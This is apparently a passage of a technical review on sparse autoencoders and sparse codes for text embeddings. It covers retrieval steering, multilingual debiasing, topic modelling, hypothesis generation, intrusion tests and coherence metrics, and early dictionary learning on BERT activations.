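Most later work starts from embeddings made by large pretrained models. In dense retrieval, a search engine embeds the query and every document, then ranks the documents by the dot product or cosine between their vectors and the query's. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Neill, Wu and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on OpenAI embeddings of 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine learning abstracts. The dictionaries had 3,072 to 9,216 latents, with 16 to 64 active for each embedding.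 Doubling the dictionary size reduced the reconstruction error by only about 8% to 12%.

One language model wrote a label for each latent, and another used the label to predict which unseen abstracts would activate that latent. The median correlation between prediction and activation was 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy but 0.65 to 0.71 for machine learning. The correlation was lower for larger dictionaries with more active latents, probably because their latents were more specific.

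O'Neill and colleagues also found families of latents, in which a broad "parent" is active alongside several narrower "children". In astronomy, children were active with their parent about 7 to 12 times as often as with one another. In machine learning the ratio was 1.2 to 3.5, which is weak evidence of a hierarchy.

Because the decoder is linear, raising latent j by δ adds δdⱼ to the embedding, where dⱼ is the latent's atom. A user can therefore adjust one property of a query without rewriting it. O'Neill and colleagues switched off one latent in a query and increased an unrelated one, then asked a language model to identify the changes from the search results. At a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original query, its accuracy was about 20% higher than when another language model had rewritten the query in words. The edits therefore had recognisable effects, but the test didn't measure whether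 users would get better results.

Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, checked whether the codes preserve the rankings themselves. They trained a TopK autoencoder on BGE embeddings of 8.8 million web passages from the MS MARCO search collection. Squared error treats each vector separately, so they added a loss that compares rankings. For each query q, the scores of its documents become probabilities,

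P(q, d) = exp(q · d) / Σ exp(q · d′),

where the sum runs over the documents d′ being compared. The added loss is Σ P(q, d) log [P(q, d) / P(q̂, d̂)], where q̂ and d̂ are the reconstructions. It is zero when the reconstructions give the same probabilities as the original vectors.

Their main measure was mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. They also tested the autoencoder beyond its training data on BEIR, a collection of other search tasks.

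| Vectors used for search, k = 128 | MS MARCO | BEIR |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0.361 | 0.370 |
| Reconstructions | 0.346 | 0.341 |
| Sparse codes | 0.331 | 0.298 |

The sparse codes scored only 0.276 on MS MARCO when trained without the ranking loss. With the loss added, they kept 92% of the original score on MS MARCO but only 81% on BEIR.

A little algebra helps to explain why the codes do worse than the reconstructions. If a query has weights aᵢ and a document has weights bⱼ, then, leaving out the bias, the two scores are

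reconstructions: Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ),

codes: Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ.

When two texts are compared by their sparse codes, a latent adds to the score only if it is active in both. If a query activates a latent for cars and a document activates one for vehicles, those two latents don't count as a match. The reconstructions can still match because the two latents' atoms overlap.

A passage about divorce lawyers' fees activates latents labelled with words for costs, time and government, but also one labelled "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions", so either the latent or its automatic label mixes two meanings of "court". Steering worked in the examples Kang and colleagues chose. For a query about the purpose of university education, raising a latent for employment increased job-related passages in the top five from two to three, and raising one for learning increased matching passages from three to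 five. *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, a 2025 paper that also applied autoencoders to passage embeddings, criticizes earlier work for explaining the vectors more than the search results.

### Removing language identity

Multilingual embeddings tend to place texts in the same language close together, so a search with a Chinese query may rank irrelevant Chinese passages above relevant English ones. In *LANGSAE EDITING*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this bias from stored embeddings without running the embedding model again. They trained a TopK autoencoder with 262,144 latents on 1,024-dimensional embeddings from multilingual-e5-large. They recorded how often each latent was active in each of ten languages, set selected latents to zero, and decoded the result into an ordinary embedding.

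The researchers selected latents that were active in at least 99.9% of the texts in at least one language. Some met this threshold in only one language and others in several. They tested the method by searching a mixed-language collection of passages from the Belebele reading test, with every passage included in all ten languages. The score, nDCG@20, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top of the first 20 results.

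| Treatment of the embeddings | nDCG@20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.536 |
| Remove the directions of greatest variation | 0.539 |
| Encode and decode without masking | 0.541 |
| Mask latents frequent in one language only | 0.518 |
| Mask these and latents frequent in several languages | 0.653 |

The gains varied widely between languages. Scores for Chinese queries rose from 0.340 to 0.695, while those for Russian barely changed (0.274 to 0.277). The average number of irrelevant Chinese-language passages in the top 20 for a Chinese query fell from 17.0 to 5.3.

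The controls show that masking caused the improvement, but not that the masked latents represent language identity. Masking the latents specific to one language made search worse, and search improved only when the mask included latents frequent in several languages. A latent active in almost every Chinese text moves those texts' embeddings in the same direction. Subtracting the average Chinese embedding might remove much of that shift, but Kim and colleagues did not test this simpler method.

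The method is also sensitive to its settings. Lowering the threshold from 99.9% to 99.7% reduced the score to 0.482, worse than no treatment, and lowering it to 99.5% reduced the score to 0.087. With another embedding model, jina-embeddings-v3, the method raised the score only from 0.540 to 0.543. The codes are also not very sparse. An average text has about 3,457 active latents, more than three times the number of coordinates in the original vector, so the autoencoder's nearly perfect reconstruction is little evidence that its atoms are meaningful.

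### Pooling before or after encoding

An embedding model of this type pools a text's token vectors into one vector by averaging them. Researchers can get a sparse code for the whole text by encoding the pooled vector, as Kim and colleagues did, or by encoding each token vector and pooling the codes.

The two orders give different results because the encoder is non-linear. Let uₜ be a latent's pre-activation on token t. The pre-activation of the averaged vector is the average of the uₜ, so with a ReLU the two codes are

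encode the average: max(0, average of uₜ),

average the codes: average of max(0, uₜ).

Suppose a ten-token review mentions food poisoning once, and the relevant latent has a pre-activation of 5 on that token and −1 on the other nine. Encoding the averaged vector gives a pre-activation of −0.4, so the latent is inactive. Averaging the token codes gives 0.5, and taking their maximum gives 5. If the pre-activation is 0.5 on every token, all three methods give 0.5.

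Encoding the pooled vector shows which properties the embedding contains, so it is the right choice for explaining a search engine that uses that embedding. Pooling the token codes shows which features occur anywhere in the text, including some that the embedding may have lost.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, pool token codes to describe texts. They run each document through Llama 3.3 70B, encode its activations with an existing autoencoder of 65,536 latents, and keep each latent's maximum over all tokens. Llama doesn't need to have written the texts, so they can come from any source. Comparing how often each latent was active in answers from different chatbots suggested, for example, that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. When a language model judged this, the difference was 20 percentage points.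 Finding such differences by asking a language model directly cost two to eight times as much.

In another test, they hid ten texts with artificial patterns, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They then looked for pairs of latents that often occurred together but had unrelated labels. This method recovered the hidden patterns, while a language model that read the collection found them only when the texts were in certain orders.

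Taking the maximum ignores how often a feature occurs. Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, instead count the tokens on which each latent is strongly active:

count of latent i in document d = number of tokens t with aᵢ(t) > qᵢ,

where qᵢ is the 80th percentile of that latent's non-zero activations. Each latent therefore has its own standard for "strong", and weak activations don't add to the count.

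### Topics, hypotheses and search indexes

Zheng and colleagues use these counts for topic modelling, which describes each document as a mixture of themes found across the collection. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard method, treats a topic as a probability distribution over words. Their version uses a distribution over latents, after a language model has removed those that seem spurious or irrelevant to topics. For a poem by Phillis Wheatley about being brought from Africa to America, both versions found a religious topic. Ordinary LDA's other main topics were general poetic themes, while the new version found one about history and civic life and another about race and cultural identity. Across eight collections, the new topic models matched or beat older ones on coherence, and a language model judged their topics better.

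*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to connect the two methods. It starts from a topic model in which a document's embedding is a sum of contributions from a few topics, each scattered around a central direction. If the scatter shrinks to zero and the number of active topics is fixed, finding the most probable topics becomes the problem that a fixed-sparsity autoencoder solves. On this view, an atom learned from document embeddings is a theme and need not correspond to a step in the embedding model's computation. *Beyond Top Words* (2026) also builds topics from autoencoders trained on document embeddings.

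Themes can also suggest explanations for outcomes. HypotheSAEs, from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, looks for properties of texts that predict something about them, such as whether readers click on a headline. It has three steps:

1. Train a TopK autoencoder on embeddings of the texts.
2. Select the latents that best predict the outcome, using a regression with an L1 penalty.
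3. Ask a language model to describe each selected latent by comparing texts that activate it strongly and weakly.

The description becomes the hypothesis, so it has to predict the outcome too. Let S be the difference in average outcome between texts with and without a property, with outcomes between 0 and 1. Movva and colleagues prove that

S(description) ≥ S(latent) − δ,

where δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of texts without the property and without the latent). Precision and recall measure how well the description and the latent agree. If a latent separates outcomes by 0.20, precision and recall are both 0.9, and 95% of texts lack the property and the latent, δ is about 0.105. The description must then separate outcomes by at least 0.095.

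"Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation" compares HypotheSAEs with a topic model (BERTopic) and two methods that rely more on language models. Each method produced 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets: headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. GPT-4o-mini then marked which held-out texts fitted each hypothesis. AUC measures how well the hypotheses predict outcomes, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

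| Method | Significant hypotheses, of 60 | Headlines, AUC | Speeches, AUC | Cost for speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 45 | 0.69 | 0.70 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 24 | 0.66 | 0.65 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 23 | 0.62 | 0.64 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 20 | 0.65 | 0.68 | $11.02 |

Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, while those that asked the reader a question got fewer. Each effect was small, and none of the significant headline hypotheses from HypotheSAEs had an AUC above 0.58 on its own. The main advantage of HypotheSAEs is that it finds many distinct predictors with little computation. For speeches, 28 of the 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run still predicted the speaker's party after Movva and colleagues controlled for 300 phrases that earlier researchers had linked to the parties. These tests compared the written descriptions with new texts, so a hypothesis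 can be correct even if its latent explains the embedding model poorly.

Sparse codes can also make search more efficient, because an index needs to store only the positions and values of the active latents. The usual way to shorten an embedding is Matryoshka training, which makes the first few coordinates usable on their own. In *Beyond Matryoshka*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead kept a long vector but made it sparse. On image retrieval, their codes were more accurate than Matryoshka embeddings and nearly as accurate as the full vectors.

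Sparse latents can replace words in a search index. Kang and colleagues found that a few of their latents are very common and most are rare, as with words, although the common latents are less dominant than common words. *Latent Terms* (2026) reports that vocabularies extracted from dense retrievers are ready for use with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. *From Tokens to Concepts* (2026) trains a search model called SAE-SPLADE. The original SPLADE gives each text weights on words from a language model's vocabulary, and SAE-SPLADE replaces those words with autoencoder latents. In multilingual tests, SAE-SPLADE was slightly more accurate than SPLADE and substantially more efficient, but less accurate than mColBERT, which stores several dense vectors per text and needs more computation.

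## Human intrusion tests and automatic coherence scores

The oldest way to judge a latent is to read the words or sentences on which it has the largest weights. Murphy and colleagues did this for five random dimensions of each model. One of the SVD lists is "get, no, features, music, via", while two of the NNSE lists are "delhi, india, bombay, chennai, madras" and "nosy, averse, leery, unsympathetic, snotty".

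Lists like these are weak evidence, even when the contrast is striking. In many papers the printed lists are hand-picked, and even a random sample of five is little evidence about the other 995. If only 55% of all dimensions were coherent, five random ones would still all look coherent about one time in 20. Readers also find patterns easily. In the BERT experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, people found a pattern in the top sentences for 82% of randomly chosen directions.

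A list of top words also leaves out almost all the words for which a latent is active. In the largest NNSE model, the average dimension is non-zero for about 1,818 words, so a list of five covers 0.3% of them.

### The word intrusion test

In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) replaced reading through topic models' word lists with a task that has a right answer. They mixed a topic's five most probable words with one intruder and asked people to pick the word that didn't belong. Most people quickly find the intruder in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they can only guess in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire".

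Murphy and colleagues adapted the test to word vectors:

1. Rank the whole vocabulary by weight on one dimension.
2. Take the top five words. Later studies took four.
3. Choose an intruder at random from the words that are in the bottom half of this ranking but in the top 10% for some other dimension.
4. Shuffle the words and ask several people to pick the one that doesn't belong.
5. Repeat for many dimensions and count how often people pick the intruder.

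The intruder ranks low in the dimension being tested, so it is unlikely to share that dimension's theme. It is chosen to rank high in another dimension so that people don't reject it just because it is an obscure word.

One NNSE item was "bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly, toilet". The intruder, "quickly", is the only adverb, so a person could find it from grammar alone. Chang and colleagues had told their participants to consider meaning and ignore grammar and spelling. They had also removed proper nouns, because early trials required too much encyclopaedic knowledge.

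A low score does not always mean that a topic has no theme. One of Chang and colleagues' topics had the top words "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis". Four of the five are clearly about politics, but seven of the eight participants picked "taxis" instead of the real intruder. At most one participant can have found the intruder, a lower rate than the one in six expected from guessing.

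The study also found that a better statistical fit did not make topics more coherent. The correlated topic model usually predicted unseen documents best, but people found its topics the least coherent. This is a reason not to treat good reconstruction as evidence that a sparse code is readable.

### Scores for NNSE, SPOWV and SPINE

The papers that introduced NNSE, SPOWV and SPINE each include an intrusion test.

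| Paper | Vectors | Dimensions | Intruder found | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSE | SVD | 50 | 44.0% | 17% |
| NNSE | NNSE | 50 | 72.0% | 17% |
| NNSE | SVD | 300 | 46.3% | 17% |
| NNSE | NNSE | 300 | 92.3% | 17% |
| NNSE | SVD | 1,000 | 27.7% | 17% |
| NNSE | NNSE | 1,000 | 85.7% | 17% |
| SPOWV | Four dense sets | 48 to 300 | 57% | 20% |
| SPOWV | SPOWV from the same sets | 500 to 3,000 | 71% | 20% |
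| SPINE | GloVe | 300 | 23.0% | 20% |
| SPINE | SPOWV from GloVe | 1,000 | 28.2% | 20% |
| SPINE | SPINE from GloVe | 1,000 | 68.4% | 20% |
| SPINE | word2vec | 300 | 26.1% | 20% |
| SPINE | SPOWV from word2vec | 1,000 | 41.8% | 20% |
| SPINE | SPINE from word2vec | 1,000 | 74.8% | 20% |

In every comparison, people found the intruder more often with sparse codes than with dense vectors. The gap was largest for NNSE. NNSE was most coherent at 300 dimensions but needed at least 1,000 to do well on tests of word meaning.

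The gap is smaller for SPOWV, but all three of Faruqui and colleagues' judges did better with the sparse codes, with scores rising from 61%, 53% and 56% to 71%, 70% and 72%. Their average accuracy rose from 57% to 71%, and agreement between them rose from 70% to 77%. The paper's text describes the rise from 57% to 71% as a rise in agreement, but its table shows that it is in average accuracy.

People can agree on an answer much more often than they get it right. If three people guess at random among five words, at least two will agree 52% of the time and all three will agree 4% of the time. In Subramanian and colleagues' test on GloVe, at least two agreed on 76% of questions and all three on 22%, yet they found the intruder only 23% of the time. They must often have agreed on the same wrong word because they saw a different pattern in the list from the one the dimension had produced.

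### Why SPOWV scored 71% in one test and 28% in another

Subramanian and colleagues' scores for SPOWV, 28.2% and 41.8%, are far below the 71% that Faruqui and colleagues reported. Both tests used four top words and one intruder, but they differed in other ways:

- **Choice of dimensions:** Faruqui and colleagues took the 25 dimensions with the highest variance from each of four sets of vectors. Subramanian and colleagues took 300 at random from each code.
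- **Code length:** The original SPOWV codes had up to 3,000 latents. The later ones had 1,000, to match SPINE.
- **Starting vectors:** The original test combined codes made from GloVe, skip-gram, global context and multilingual vectors. The later test used only GloVe and word2vec, and scored them separately.
- **Annotators:** Faruqui and colleagues averaged the scores of three judges. Subramanian and colleagues hired crowd workers and took the majority answer of three, choosing one at random if all three disagreed.

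The dense vectors also scored much lower in the later test, 23% to 26% compared with 57%. Much of the difference therefore probably comes from the tests and the starting vectors, not from SPOWV itself. The choice of dimensions is a likely cause because it affects both dense and sparse vectors, but neither paper varied these conditions one at a time.

Majority voting is an unlikely explanation, because it usually raises scores. Suppose each of three people finds the intruder 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other four words. At least two people are right 64.8% of the time. In another 21.6% of cases, all three give different answers and one is correct, so a random choice among them is right a third of the time. The majority score is therefore 72%.

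The comparison also gives SPINE an advantage, because Subramanian and colleagues chose its settings using an automatic coherence score designed to match human judgement, whereas Faruqui and colleagues chose SPOWV's settings for a word-similarity task. This difference could explain some, but probably not all, of SPINE's lead of 33 to 40 points.

SPINE did less well in a later test. Prouteau, Dugué and colleagues (2022), in *Are Embedding Spaces Interpretable?*, trained it on French news with a vocabulary of 323,000 words, compared with 15,000 in the original. They showed 19 master's students three top words and an intruder in each task, and let them record when they were unsure. The students were certain of the right answer in 36% of tasks and hesitated between the intruder and another word in a further 20%. They were certain but wrong in 14%, and saw no connection among the words in 19%.

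Prouteau and colleagues attribute the lower score mainly to the larger vocabulary. This is plausible because a larger vocabulary can put rare words among the top words for a dimension. But the language, the starting vectors and the form of the answers also changed, so the size of the vocabulary effect is unknown.

### Scoring coherence automatically

Human tests are slow and expensive, so researchers looked for a formula that would give similar results. (Some intruder tests now use language models instead of people.) *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence* (Newman, Lau and colleagues, 2010) asked people to rate topics directly and then compared many ways of scoring the same topics. Most of these methods score the similarity of each pair of words in a topic's top ten, and the topic's coherence is the mean or median of the 45 scores.

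One of the best methods was also simple. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur together than chance predicts. Newman and colleagues computed it from p(v, w), the probability that words v and w occur in the same ten-word stretch of Wikipedia, and the probabilities of each word alone, p(v) and p(w). For topics from news articles, its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.77 using the mean and 0.78 using the median. The corresponding figures for agreement between the human raters were 0.73 and 0.79. All the raters gave the highest mark to "space, earth, moon, science, scientist, light, nasa, mission, planet, mars" and the lowest to "king, bond, berry, bill, ray, rate, james, treas, byrd, key".

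*Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models* (Mimno, Wallach and colleagues, 2011) instead uses a log conditional probability, log [p(v, w) / p(v)], where v is the higher-ranked word. The counts come from the documents used to build the topics, so the score needs no outside text.

PMI gives very high scores to rare pairs. Suppose two words always occur together. If each appears in one in 1,000 stretches of text, their PMI is log 1,000, or 6.9. If each appears in one in a million, their PMI is 13.8, although the words are no more closely connected. *Machine Reading Tea Leaves* (Lau, Newman and Baldwin, 2014) corrected for this by dividing PMI by −log p(v, w). Both pairs then score 1, and words that occur together no more often than chance score 0.

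Lau and colleagues also automated the intrusion test by training a program to find the intruder from how often each word occurs with the others. Researchers insert the intruders, so they already know the correct answers and can train the program without human answers.

### Coherence for sentences

Trifonov and colleagues adapted the same idea to the sparse sentence codes described earlier. For each latent they took the n = 10 sentences with the largest weights and removed very common words such as "the" and "is". The coherence of latent d is the average similarity over all pairs,

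coh(d) = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ sim(x_p, x_q), summed over all pairs with p < q.

They then averaged the result over all latents. They tried three measures of similarity:

- **Jaccard similarity** is the number of different words that two sentences share, divided by the number of different words in both together.
- **Bag-of-words similarity** is the cosine between the two sentences' lists of word counts.
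- **Word Mover's Distance (WMD)** is the smallest average distance that the words of one sentence must travel, in the space of word2vec vectors, to become the words of the other. Its negative serves as the similarity, so scores closer to zero are better.

For example, suppose three captions reduce to "cat lying sofa" (A), "dog lying couch" (B) and "cat scratching sofa" (C). In this example, the word2vec distances are 1 between "cat" and "dog", 0.5 between "sofa" and "couch", and 2 between "lying" and "scratching", and all other pairs of different words are farther apart.

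| Pair | Jaccard | Bag of words | Negative WMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/3 = 0.33 | −(1 + 0 + 0.5)/3 = −0.50 |
| A and C | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/3 = 0.67 | −(0 + 2 + 0)/3 = −0.67 |
| B and C | 0/6 = 0 | 0/3 = 0 | −(1 + 2 + 0.5)/3 = −1.17 |
| Coherence | 0.23 | 0.33 | −0.78 |

Jaccard and bag-of-words similarity place the two captions about cats and sofas closest together. WMD places the two captions about pets lying down closest, because it treats "sofa" and "couch" as nearly the same. The choice of measure can therefore affect which of two reasonable latents looks more coherent.

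These are the results for photo captions and film dialogue. The columns marked "random" use ten sentences drawn at random from all those that activate a latent, instead of the top ten.

| Codes | Captions, Jaccard | Captions, bag of words | Captions, WMD | Captions, WMD, random | Dialogue, WMD | Dialogue, WMD, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of sentences | 0.05 | 0.10 | −3.12 | | −2.06 | |
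| Dense | 0.08 | 0.14 | −3.00 | −3.12 | −1.85 | −2.02 |
| k-SVD, k = 100 | 0.07 | 0.12 | −3.08 | −3.11 | −1.99 | −2.01 |
| k-SVD, k = 50 | 0.08 | 0.13 | −3.03 | −3.10 | −2.01 | −2.01 |
| k-SVD, k = 20 | 0.11 | 0.18 | −2.88 | −3.08 | −1.91 | −2.01 |
| k-SVD, k = 15 | 0.11 | 0.19 | −2.86 | −3.06 | −1.88 | −1.98 |
| k-Sparse, k = 100 | 0.08 | 0.14 | −3.02 | −3.09 | −2.01 | −2.08 |
| k-Sparse, k = 50 | 0.09 | 0.15 | −2.96 | −3.06 | −1.95 | −2.05 |
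| k-Sparse, k = 20 | 0.11 | 0.17 | −2.85 | −3.00 | −1.82 | −1.99 |
| k-Sparse, k = 15 | 0.11 | 0.18 | −2.86 | −3.01 | −1.76 | −1.98 |
| Sparsemax, τ = 50 | 0.04 | 0.07 | −3.25 | −3.27 | −2.13 | −2.02 |
| Sparsemax, τ = 20 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −3.29 | −3.35 | −2.02 | −1.89 |
| Sparsemax, τ = 10 | 0.04 | 0.07 | −3.25 | −3.31 | −2.01 | −1.96 |

On captions, k-SVD with k = 15 scores −2.86, compared with −3.00 for the dense vectors. This gain of 0.14 is modest, and slightly larger than the dense vectors' gain over random pairs. Trifonov and colleagues report that groups of captions with related subjects usually score between −2.8 and −2.2, so the average k-SVD latent falls just below that range.

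The gain also depends on the data and the method. On film dialogue, every k-SVD code has a worse WMD score than the dense vectors, and only the two sparsest k-Sparse codes have a better one. On captions, the top sentences for Sparsemax latents are less alike than random pairs.

The "random" columns give some information about the weaker activations that top-ten lists omit. With k = 15 on captions, the top ten sentences for a k-SVD latent score 0.26 better than random pairs, but ten random active sentences score only 0.06 better, so about three-quarters of the coherence advantage is lost. The k-Sparse code with the same k also scores 0.26 better on its top ten sentences, but its random active sentences score 0.11 better.

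### Whether coherence tracks human judgement

Trifonov and colleagues checked their score only against their own reading of the latents. In their examples, the latent for things lying down scores −2.32, the one for parked vehicles scores −2.83 and one with no obvious theme scores −3.12. But the latent for captions that begin "there is a" scores −3.47, worse than random pairs, although its pattern is clear. This happens because the score excludes very common words, and the pattern is made up of them.

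Topic models have much more evidence, and the early results were encouraging. Lau and colleagues averaged the automatic scores of the topics in each of nine models and compared these averages with human ratings. With normalised PMI and reference text of the same kind, the correlation was 0.90 for Wikipedia topics and 0.98 for news topics. Ordinary PMI did nearly as well on news (0.97) but reached only 0.49 on Wikipedia. Human ratings also had a correlation of at least 0.90 with people's success at finding intruders.

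Lau and colleagues' automatic intruder test correlated with human results at 0.83 to 0.95 across whole models when the reference text matched, but at only 0.55 to 0.65 across single topics. The results of two groups of people who did the test correlated at about 0.75. Averaging over 50 to 150 topics cancels many errors, so an automatic score can be good enough for choosing between dictionaries but too unreliable for deciding which latents in one dictionary are readable.

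More recent work casts doubt on using coherence scores even to compare whole models. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) used six methods to build topics from 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science. They scored the topics with C_V, a popular coherence measure that compares the words' patterns of co-occurrence, and five philosophy students took intrusion tests on the same topics. Top2Vec had the highest coherence (0.72 to 0.80, depending on the number of topics), but the students found its intruders least often, 69% of the time. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence (0.52 to 0.62), but the students found 90% of its intruders.

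Across all six methods, the rank correlation between coherence and human success is −0.6. With so few methods this could be chance, and the confidence intervals for the human scores are wide. Still, the result does not support replacing human judges with coherence scores on specialised text. Prouteau and colleagues suggest that word co-occurrence counts may poorly predict what readers find coherent when the vocabulary is technical and abstract.

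The human test is also flawed because some intruders are easier to find than others. Prouteau and colleagues found that students did slightly worse when the intruder was closer in meaning to the top words (r = −0.145), and that intruder difficulty differed between methods. Correcting for this lowered BERTopic's score by 1.35 percentage points but did not change the methods' ranking. The NNSE, SPOWV and SPINE tests did not control for how close the intruder was in meaning to the top words.

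### What similarity among top items cannot show

Both kinds of test measure how alike a latent's top items are, so a useful latent can fail them. Past-tense verbs may have nothing else in common, so a latent for the past tense could score badly on co-occurrence. People who follow Chang and colleagues' instruction to ignore grammar would also struggle to find the intruder. Yet Zhang and colleagues' word factors suggest that tense is one of the properties that word vectors represent most clearly.

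A latent that mixes two meanings can pass an intrusion test. Kang and colleagues' search latent labelled "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions" combines sport and law, but most people would notice "banana" added to the list. A latent can also pass if its five top words share one theme and hundreds of weaker ones share another.

The tests score each latent separately, so a dictionary that contained the same coherent latent 1,000 times would score very well. Prouteau and colleagues' 2026 study added a test for such overlap. They showed people eight words, taken either from one topic or from two similar ones, and asked how many topics there were. Top2Vec, the worst method on intrusion, was the best on this test. However, people agreed with one another much less on this test than on intrusion, with kappas (agreement beyond chance) of 0.27 and 0.69 respectively.

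The tests also don't check whether a latent belongs in the code of a particular word or text. Chang and colleagues used a second task for this. People saw the start of a document and four topics, and had to pick the topic that the model had not assigned to the document. The equivalent for word vectors would be to ask which of several latents does not belong to "pear". The NNSE, SPOWV and SPINE papers only tested whether a latent's top words belonged together.

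Increasing coherence can even make a code less useful. Subramanian and colleagues found that SPINE's latents became more coherent with 2,000 or more dimensions, but the codes became much worse at other tasks. In the extreme case they describe, every word has its own latent, so the code is trivial to read but contains no information about how words are related.

The tests use only a list of the texts on which a latent is most active. For a transformer, their most important omission is the network's computation. Two latents with the same list get the same score, even if removing one would change the network's predictions and removing the other would not.

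## Sparse dictionaries for transformer activations

A dictionary of word vectors describes one fixed table, whereas researchers working with a transformer must first choose which activations to collect. They can then put the reconstructed activations back into the running network and measure how much worse its predictions become, a test that a fixed table does not allow.

### One dictionary for all the layers of BERT

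*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021), an early study of this kind, extended the word factors of Zhang and colleagues to BERT. It learned a single dictionary for the 768-dimensional activations from all 12 of BERT's layers. Sharing the dictionary makes sense because each layer adds its output to a running sum, so a direction that an early layer adds should still be present in later ones. Bruno Olshausen, who introduced sparse coding for images with Field in 1996, was a co-author.

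They minimised the usual sparse coding objective with non-negative weights, found each code with FISTA, and updated the dictionary after every batch of 200 vectors. They weighted each word in proportion to 1/√f, where f is its frequency, so that very common words such as "the" would not dominate the dictionary.

Yun and colleagues call the atoms transformer factors. To see where in the network a factor appears, they averaged its 1,000 largest weights at each layer. The factor's importance curve plots these averages against the layer number. Some curves peak in the early layers and then fall slowly, while others rise gradually and peak in the later layers. Curves for BERT's own coordinates show no such pattern.

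One factor with an early peak responds to the word "left". At layer 0, its strongest examples use the word in several senses, as in a left hand, the left wing of a party and a man who left his family. By layer 4, "left" means "departed" in all of them. Yun and colleagues then trained a logistic regression to predict from this factor's weight alone whether "left" is a verb, using the Brown corpus, in which people have marked each word's part of speech.

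| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged perceptron tagger | 92.7 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| BERT fine-tuned as a tagger | 97.5 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| One latent at layer 4 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 |

By F1, which combines precision and recall, a single latent does as well as a tagger that uses the whole of BERT. This is good evidence that BERT separates the verb from the other uses by layer 4. However, the comparison favours the latent. Its classifier had to learn about only one word, whereas the taggers label every word. Yun and colleagues also tested this factor because its strongest examples were already verbs.

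Factors that peak in later layers tend to represent patterns in phrases and sentences. For several of these factors, Yun and colleagues read the 200 strongest examples at each of four layers and counted how many fitted the pattern.

| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion, as in "56 inches (140 cm)" | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
| Institution with its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39.0% | 63.0% |
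| List of nouns | 8.0% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| US place in the form "city, state" | 51.5% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 77.5% |
| Something unfortunate happening | 94.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At layers 4 and 6, the unit-conversion factor responds to brackets and numbers, which are parts of the pattern it responds to at later layers. Other factors cover longer stretches of text. One responds to phrases that occur twice, whatever their content, and another to the opening of a biography.

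The percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because Yun and colleagues named each pattern after reading strong examples and then counted how many strong examples fitted the name. The figures therefore leave out weaker activations and cases where the pattern occurs but the factor is inactive. Some names are also doubtful. The 15 printed examples for a factor labelled "past tense" are all about critics judging works or companies releasing them, and those for "male name" include a mushroom species and a dinosaur.

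A test with edited sentences raises the same doubt about a factor for consecutive adjectives. Its weight was 9.5 on a review that called an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". Replacing the listed adjectives with neutral ones, such as "smooth" and "electronic", lowered the weight to 6.2. Removing most of the list but keeping "thrilling" lowered it only to 7.8. If the factor represented only consecutive adjectives, the neutral list should have scored higher than the shortened one. The factor probably responds partly to the enthusiastic language of reviews.

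All of this evidence is about what activates a factor. Yun and colleagues did not change any factors inside BERT, so they could not tell whether the network uses them.

### The first autoencoder studies

Yun and colleagues trained their dictionary on 40 million vectors in about two days on one graphics card. At that speed, the 8 billion vectors in one later study would have taken more than a year. Autoencoders made training on that many vectors practical because they don't have to search for each vector's sparse code.

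Sharkey, Braun and Millidge published Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* in December 2022. They made artificial activations from 512 known directions in 256 dimensions and trained a ReLU autoencoder on them with an L1 penalty. To their surprise, it recovered nearly all the directions when the penalty was in the right range.

The results were less clear for the MLP neurons of a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. If a dictionary has found the true directions, a larger dictionary trained on the same data should contain them too. But the average cosine similarity between each atom and its closest counterpart in a larger dictionary never exceeded about 0.4. No latents died even in the largest dictionary, which the researchers took as very weak evidence that the model had more than 100,000 features.

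Sharkey later regretted publishing that number and suspected that the autoencoders had not trained long enough. The training loss also divided the L1 penalty by the number of latents, which made the penalty weaker in larger dictionaries and may be another reason why no latents died.

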